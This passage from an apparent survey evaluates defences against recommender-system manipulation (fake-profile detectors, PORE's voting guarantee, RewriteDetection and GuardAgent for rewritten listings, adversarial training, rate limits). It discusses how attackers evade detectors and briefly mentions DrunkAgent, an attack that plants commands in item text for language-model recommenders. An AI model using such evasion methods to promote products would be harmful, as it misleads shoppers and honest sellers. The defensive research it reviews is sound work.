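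Studies that start from the markets do not rely on the platform's detection, but they miss other sellers. Xu and colleagues could identify a seller only by accepting one of the seller's tasks, and their account did not qualify for many of them. Their data therefore probably underrepresent sellers who were choosier about workers, and Taobao may have caught even fewer of those sellers. He and colleagues studied Facebook groups that anyone could find by searching. They saw almost no well-known brands in these groups and note that such brands might buy reviews through more private channels or not at all.

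Platforms also choose what to release, and a company has more reason to publish a successful detector than to publish how often its recommender promoted fraudulent products or how much it earned from them. He and colleagues point out that a platform may benefit from fake reviews that increase sales, at least in the short term. They had to infer which reviews Amazon had deleted by repeatedly downloading its public pages, and could not count the reviews it blocked before publication.

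Listings rewritten as in TextSimu would not appear in any of these records, because sellers can make the edits, which look like routine marketing, without hiring anyone. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that sellers aren't already doing this.

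## Experiments on detection and protection

A platform can make a promotion attack too expensive without stopping every fake account. Under the scoring rule modelled on Amazon's, the tray's seller needed three fake profiles to put the tray ahead of the mug on Ana's list. If the toy shop removes 80% of fake profiles before it updates its scores, the seller has to create about 15 to have three left. Removing a share d of fake profiles multiplies the number an attacker must create by 1/(1 − d), so the attacker needs ten times as many at a detection rate of 90% and fifty times as many at 98%.

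*Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (2023) sets three goals for a defence: attacked items should stay as popular as they were before the attack, recommendations should remain accurate, and the extra computing time should be tolerable. It also matters whether the attacker in a test could adapt to the defence, because a detector that catches earlier attacks may miss one designed to evade it.

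### Separating fake profiles from real users

Most detectors look for statistical differences between fake and real accounts. Some train a classifier on features of each account's ratings, such as how far they are from the average. Others start with a few suspicious actions and spread the suspicion to linked accounts and items. According to *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024), detectors often depend on assumptions about how attackers behave or on labelled examples of attacks, which a platform may not have when it faces a new attack.

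*SemanticShield* (2025), a detector that uses a language model, did well on two unseen attacks, including Rong and colleagues' attack on federated recommenders. It detected 96.67% to 100% of the fake profiles on film, news and clothing data and wrongly flagged 0.07% to 0.51% of real users. The detection rates are all multiples of 1/60, so each test may have included only about 60 fake profiles.

Those false alarm rates are far below the 13% in the screening test by Huang and colleagues, but they matter more when the attacker uses few accounts. At these rates, on a platform with a million users, a detector that caught all of an attacker's 500 accounts would also flag between 700 and 5,100 real users. Instead of deleting the flagged accounts, the platform could ask their users for further verification or give their activity less weight.

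Mao and colleagues tested whether detectors could find the few fake profiles used by IndirectAD, their attack that promotes a target through an easier trigger item. They report the AUC, the probability that a random fake profile gets a higher suspicion score than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. An existing detector that spreads suspicion between linked accounts had an AUC of at most 0.22, so it usually ranked the fake profiles as less suspicious than real ones. A platform that didn't already know which accounts were fake would have no reason to reverse the scores, which would raise the AUC to at least 0.78 but make the detector fail on the attacks it was built to find.

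The researchers also built a simple detector that scores each profile by how often its items occur together across the dataset. The table shows its results on Amazon books with ten fake profiles.

| Attack | Fake profiles containing both trigger and target | Target's HR@20 | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RevAdv | Not applicable | 0.31% | 0.60 |
| IndirectAD | 100% | 0.74% | 0.72 |
| IndirectAD | 70% | 0.55% | 0.67 |
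| IndirectAD | 50% | 0.61% | 0.72 |
| IndirectAD | 30% | 0.40% | 0.61 |

An attacker who weakened the link between the two items was harder to detect but lost almost half the exposure. With only ten fake profiles, though, chance could account for much of the difference in AUC. Even the highest AUC, 0.72, would be of little use alone, because it means that on average 28% of the dataset's 21,965 users, or about 6,100 people, looked more suspicious than a fake profile.

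### Letting many small models vote

A different approach is to limit what any fake account can do, so that the platform doesn't have to identify it. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this with a mathematical guarantee.

1. Pick a random subset of users, such as 200 of the 943 in MovieLens 100K.
2. Train a recommender on that subset alone and let it vote for one item for each user in it.
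3. Repeat this, by default 100,000 times.
4. Recommend the ten items with the most votes to each user.

A fake account can influence only the models trained on subsets that include it. With one fake account, 79% of the subsets do not include it, and the models trained on them vote exactly as they would have without the attack.

The guarantee is that at least r of a chosen set of items, such as the user's original top ten, stay on the list whatever the fake accounts do. A simplified calculation gives its upper limit. Suppose a share q of the models saw no fake account and split their votes evenly among r genuine items, so that each item gets q/r. To leave fewer than r of these on a list of ten, the attacker must get 11 − r other items into the top ten, using the remaining 1 − q of the votes. The attacker cannot do this if

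q/r > (1 − q)/(11 − r), which simplifies to r < 11q

| Fake accounts | Subsets without a fake account (q) | Most places the guarantee can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 8 |
| 2 | 62% | 6 |
| 5 | 30% | 3 |
| 10 | 9% | 1 |
| 11 | 7% | 0 |

These figures are best cases, since real models spread their votes over more items. On the larger MovieLens 1M, with subsets of 500 users, the same calculation gives a guarantee against at most 27 fake accounts, or 0.45% of users. Smaller subsets would extend the guarantee to more fake accounts but leave each model with less training data.

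The voting system did not make recommendations less accurate on MovieLens 100K. Without an attack, 33.3% of its top-ten recommendations were films that the user had rated in the held-out data, compared with 33.1% for one ordinary recommender of the same type. However, that test used subsets of 300 users. With subsets of that size, the guarantee covers at most six fake accounts instead of ten.

Jia and colleagues assume the attacker knows all the data and the algorithm, and their proof covers any ratings the fake accounts might submit. The guarantee therefore holds even if the attacker knows about the defence. But it applies to attacks that try to make recommendations worse in general. A promotion attack needs only one of the ten places on the list, and the guarantee leaves at least two uncovered even when there is only one fake account. The researchers leave to future work a guarantee against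 promotion, which would have to limit how many real users could see the target.

They also suggest limiting how many items each account can rate. Their proof allows a fake account to rate all 1,682 films, although real users rate about 106 on average. A tighter limit could strengthen the guarantee without requiring the platform to detect fake accounts.

### Checking item text

None of these methods affects a seller who only rewrites a listing. Wang and colleagues designed RewriteDetection to catch text produced by TextSimu, their attack that imitates popular items. It splits a description in two, gives the first part to a language model and asks for a continuation several times. If the continuations closely match the real second part, a language model probably wrote the description. The detector also puts each continuation into the recommender and checks how much the item's exposure changes.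 The final score is

S = S_A + β · S_R

S_A measures the overlap in wording, S_R measures the change in exposure, and β sets the balance between them. Suppose a listing ends with "holds a teapot and four cups" and the continuation is "holds a teapot and two mugs". Three of the five two-word sequences match, so the overlap for that length is 0.6. The full method adds the overlaps for several sequence lengths and averages over the continuations.

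RewriteDetection reached an F1 score of 0.93 to 0.96 on the three Amazon datasets. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious texts that the detector flags). The best language model fine-tuned for the same task scored 0.87 to 0.88, and models without such training scored at most 0.70.

Overlap in wording may account for nearly all of the detector's performance. S_R is the change in an item's exposure divided by the number of recommendations for all items. If that number includes all 50 places on every user's list, an item that reaches 7.42% of users, TextSimu's best result on beauty products, has an S_R of at most 0.0015. For exposure alone to reach the detector's threshold of 0.1, β would have to be at least 67. The published settings do not include β.

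If so, the detector mainly identifies text written by language models, and honest sellers also use these models to write accurate descriptions. Wang and colleagues did not test the detector on such descriptions, or against an attacker who knew how it worked. Their exposure score also treats gains and losses alike, so an honest listing could look more suspicious because the item gets fewer recommendations with its original wording than with the continuation.

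*GuardAgent* detects signs of manipulation rather than signs that a language model was used. Its detector is a language model with a written list of rules. During training, the detector compares an original title with a manipulated one and labels one of them malicious. After every three mistakes, a language model revises the rules. The detector then classifies each new title using the final rules and the three most similar labelled examples.

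The researchers tested the detection method on six older attacks, ranging from typing errors to rewriting by ChatGPT. It caught 88% of manipulated titles and wrongly flagged 3% of original ones on Amazon musical instruments, compared with 68% and 1% on Yelp businesses. Synonyms were the hardest changes to detect. A common alternative, which flags text that has low probability under a language model, caught only 1–2% of manipulated titles.

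The next table applies these rates to a marketplace with 100,000 listings, 1,000 of them manipulated. The RewriteDetection figures are based on the assumption that half of the texts in the original test were malicious.

| Detector and data | Manipulated listings caught | Honest listings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RewriteDetection, beauty | 925 | About 5,000 |
| GuardAgent, musical instruments | 880 | About 3,000 |
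| GuardAgent, Yelp | 680 | About 1,000 |

The detectors were tested on different attacks, so the table doesn't show which is better. In every row, most flagged listings are honest. If 30% of honest sellers wrote with a language model and RewriteDetection flagged their text as often as it flags TextSimu's, it would flag about 31,000 honest listings. The GuardAgent paper recommends human review for important decisions because false alarms could harm legitimate sellers.

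In another test, GuardAgent caught every case of DrunkAgent, an attack missing from its training data. But DrunkAgent's text contains conspicuous commands and long runs of exclamation marks. The result shows that the rules can work on another kind of attack, but not that they would catch fluent descriptions like TextSimu's or text written to evade the rules.

### Training with altered images and text

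A platform can train its recommender to be less sensitive to manipulated content instead of trying to find that content. *Band Together* (Xian, Yang and Yu, May 2026) applied this idea, called adversarial training, to recommenders that use both images and text.

1. Take a user, an item they chose and an item they did not choose.
2. Find small changes to the image and text embeddings of both items that would most disturb their correct order.
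3. Update the model so that it ranks the items correctly with and without the changes.

The third step minimises the ordinary ranking error plus λ times the error on the altered items, where a larger λ puts more emphasis on resisting attacks. The platform can't know which item a seller will promote, so the method treats every item as a possible target. It also coordinates the image and text changes, because the most effective image change and the most effective text change may appeal to different users.

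The table shows the results under the strongest attack tested, in which the attacker knew the model's parameters and could change each image or text embedding by up to 10% of its length. The targets were unpopular items, and the hit ratios are for the top 50. The last column shows the relative loss in Recall@10, which measures how often the model recommended an item that the user later chose.

| Dataset and model | No attack, ordinary training | Attack, ordinary training | Attack, protected model | Loss of accuracy |
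|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby products, VBPR | 0.67% | 4.14% | 1.54% | 5% |
| Baby products, MMGCN | 0.62% | 3.42% | 0.52% | 17% |
| Sports, VBPR | 0.03% | 7.28% | 0.03% | 13% |
| Sports, MMGCN | 0.02% | 0.58% | 0.04% | 18% |
| Clothing, VBPR | 0.04% | 1.44% | 0.04% | 13% |
| Clothing, MMGCN | 0.01% | 9.13% | 0.03% | 8% |

The attack on VBPR reached about 2,600 of 35,598 users on sports products before the protective training and about nine after it. On baby products with the same model, the attack still more than doubled the target's exposure after the training.

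Xian and colleagues call the loss of accuracy acceptable, but a shop might not accept a loss of 5–18% on every customer's recommendations to prevent an attack that affects a few. *Improving the Shortest Plank* similarly objects to adversarial training in general, because preparing every user for the worst attack can make recommendations worse for the majority whom no attack would reach.

Coordinating the changes helped a lot in two of the six cases and made little difference in the other four. The two cases both used VBPR, and coordination reduced the attack's hit ratio from 0.31% to 0.04% on clothing and from 2.45% to 1.54% on baby products. It is unclear why it helped so much there, since coordination made the attack itself only slightly stronger.

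As in *VENOMREC*, the attack changed embeddings directly, which gives the simulated attacker more precise control than a real seller has. However, the 10% limit may be too strict for text, because completely rewriting a listing could move its embedding much further. The experiment did not include a complete rewrite.

### Why white-box tests remain useful

White-box attacks test a defence against the worst case, even though sellers rarely have access to the model's parameters. An operator has this access and can use it to search for weaknesses before a seller finds them by trial and error. For the same reason, the attacker in the vicinal-defence study has full knowledge of the data and the model, along with fake accounts equal to about 3% of users.

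The test has to include the whole defence, because an attacker who knows the recommender but designs profiles without considering the detector is unprepared for it. Gradient attacks alone may not be enough. Xian and colleagues write that their training works partly by disrupting the gradients that attacks follow, so a gradient attack might fail even though a harmful change exists. An attacker who uses rankings or imitates bestsellers might still find that change. A convincing test would therefore combine white-box attacks with some that don't use gradients.

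### Limiting information and feedback

Platforms can also make attacks harder by revealing less. In their 2017 study of fake joint visits, Yang and colleagues simulated a site that showed view counts in ranges instead of exact numbers. Ranges of 2,000 views reduced the attack's effect by about 40%, to roughly what an attacker could achieve without seeing any counts. The simulated attacker picked a random number within each range, so an attacker who estimated the counts better might recover some of the lost effect.

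Ranges hide the most information about little-known items. An item shown as having 0–2,000 views could have 100 or 1,900, while the uncertainty for an item with about 50,000 views is at most 4%. Users lose a useful signal of quality, and honest sellers lose information about demand. Ranges also do nothing to prevent a bandwagon attack or TextSimu, because the attacker only needs to know which items are popular.

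Yang and colleagues proposed several limits on fake visits but did not test them. One was to show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, after ten visits from the same internet address within five minutes. If this had blocked every visit beyond that limit, their single computer could have made only 720 joint visits every 12 hours instead of 2,400. They acknowledge that software and paid workers can solve CAPTCHAs, so the puzzles mostly make attacks slower and more expensive. A low threshold would also interrupt ordinary shoppers who browse quickly.

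They also suggested giving registered users more weight and limiting how much each account can add to any pair of items. In the earlier example, the attacker needed 101 joint visits with each of 90 anchors. If every account counted once per pair, the attack would take at least 101 accounts instead of a handful. Those accounts would cost only about $12 at 2024–25 phone verification prices, so the limit would need to be combined with account screening. It would also reduce the influence of people who browse without logging in.

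Limits on reading recommendations affect some attacks much more than others. If each account could read only 100 lists per day, an attacker would need 50 accounts for 50 days to collect the 250,000 lists needed to copy a recommender without real data. The limit would not affect an attacker who designs profiles from a public dataset or rewrites a listing once without checking the result.

Delays would mainly hinder attackers who learn from repeated feedback. The 640 uploads in the image attack by Cohen and colleagues would take more than 12 years if a platform processed new photos once a week. But honest sellers would also have to wait a week to correct a mistake, and a news service couldn't delay new articles that long.

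Random variation in the lists would make feedback less reliable. An attacker needs roughly 2,000 lists per version to compare two similarly effective texts, and doubling the variance of the measurements would double that number. The attacker could still learn by reading more lists, and every user would receive slightly less suitable recommendations. These figures are only estimates, because the studies of feedback-based attacks described earlier did not test delays or added noise as defences.

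Outside researchers, such as those who tracked Amazon's deleted reviews, depend on much of the same access as attackers. At 100 page loads per account per day, 50 accounts would need 100 days to make the 500,000 loads in the study of YouTube's home page. A platform could give approved researchers separate access, but it would then be choosing who audits it.
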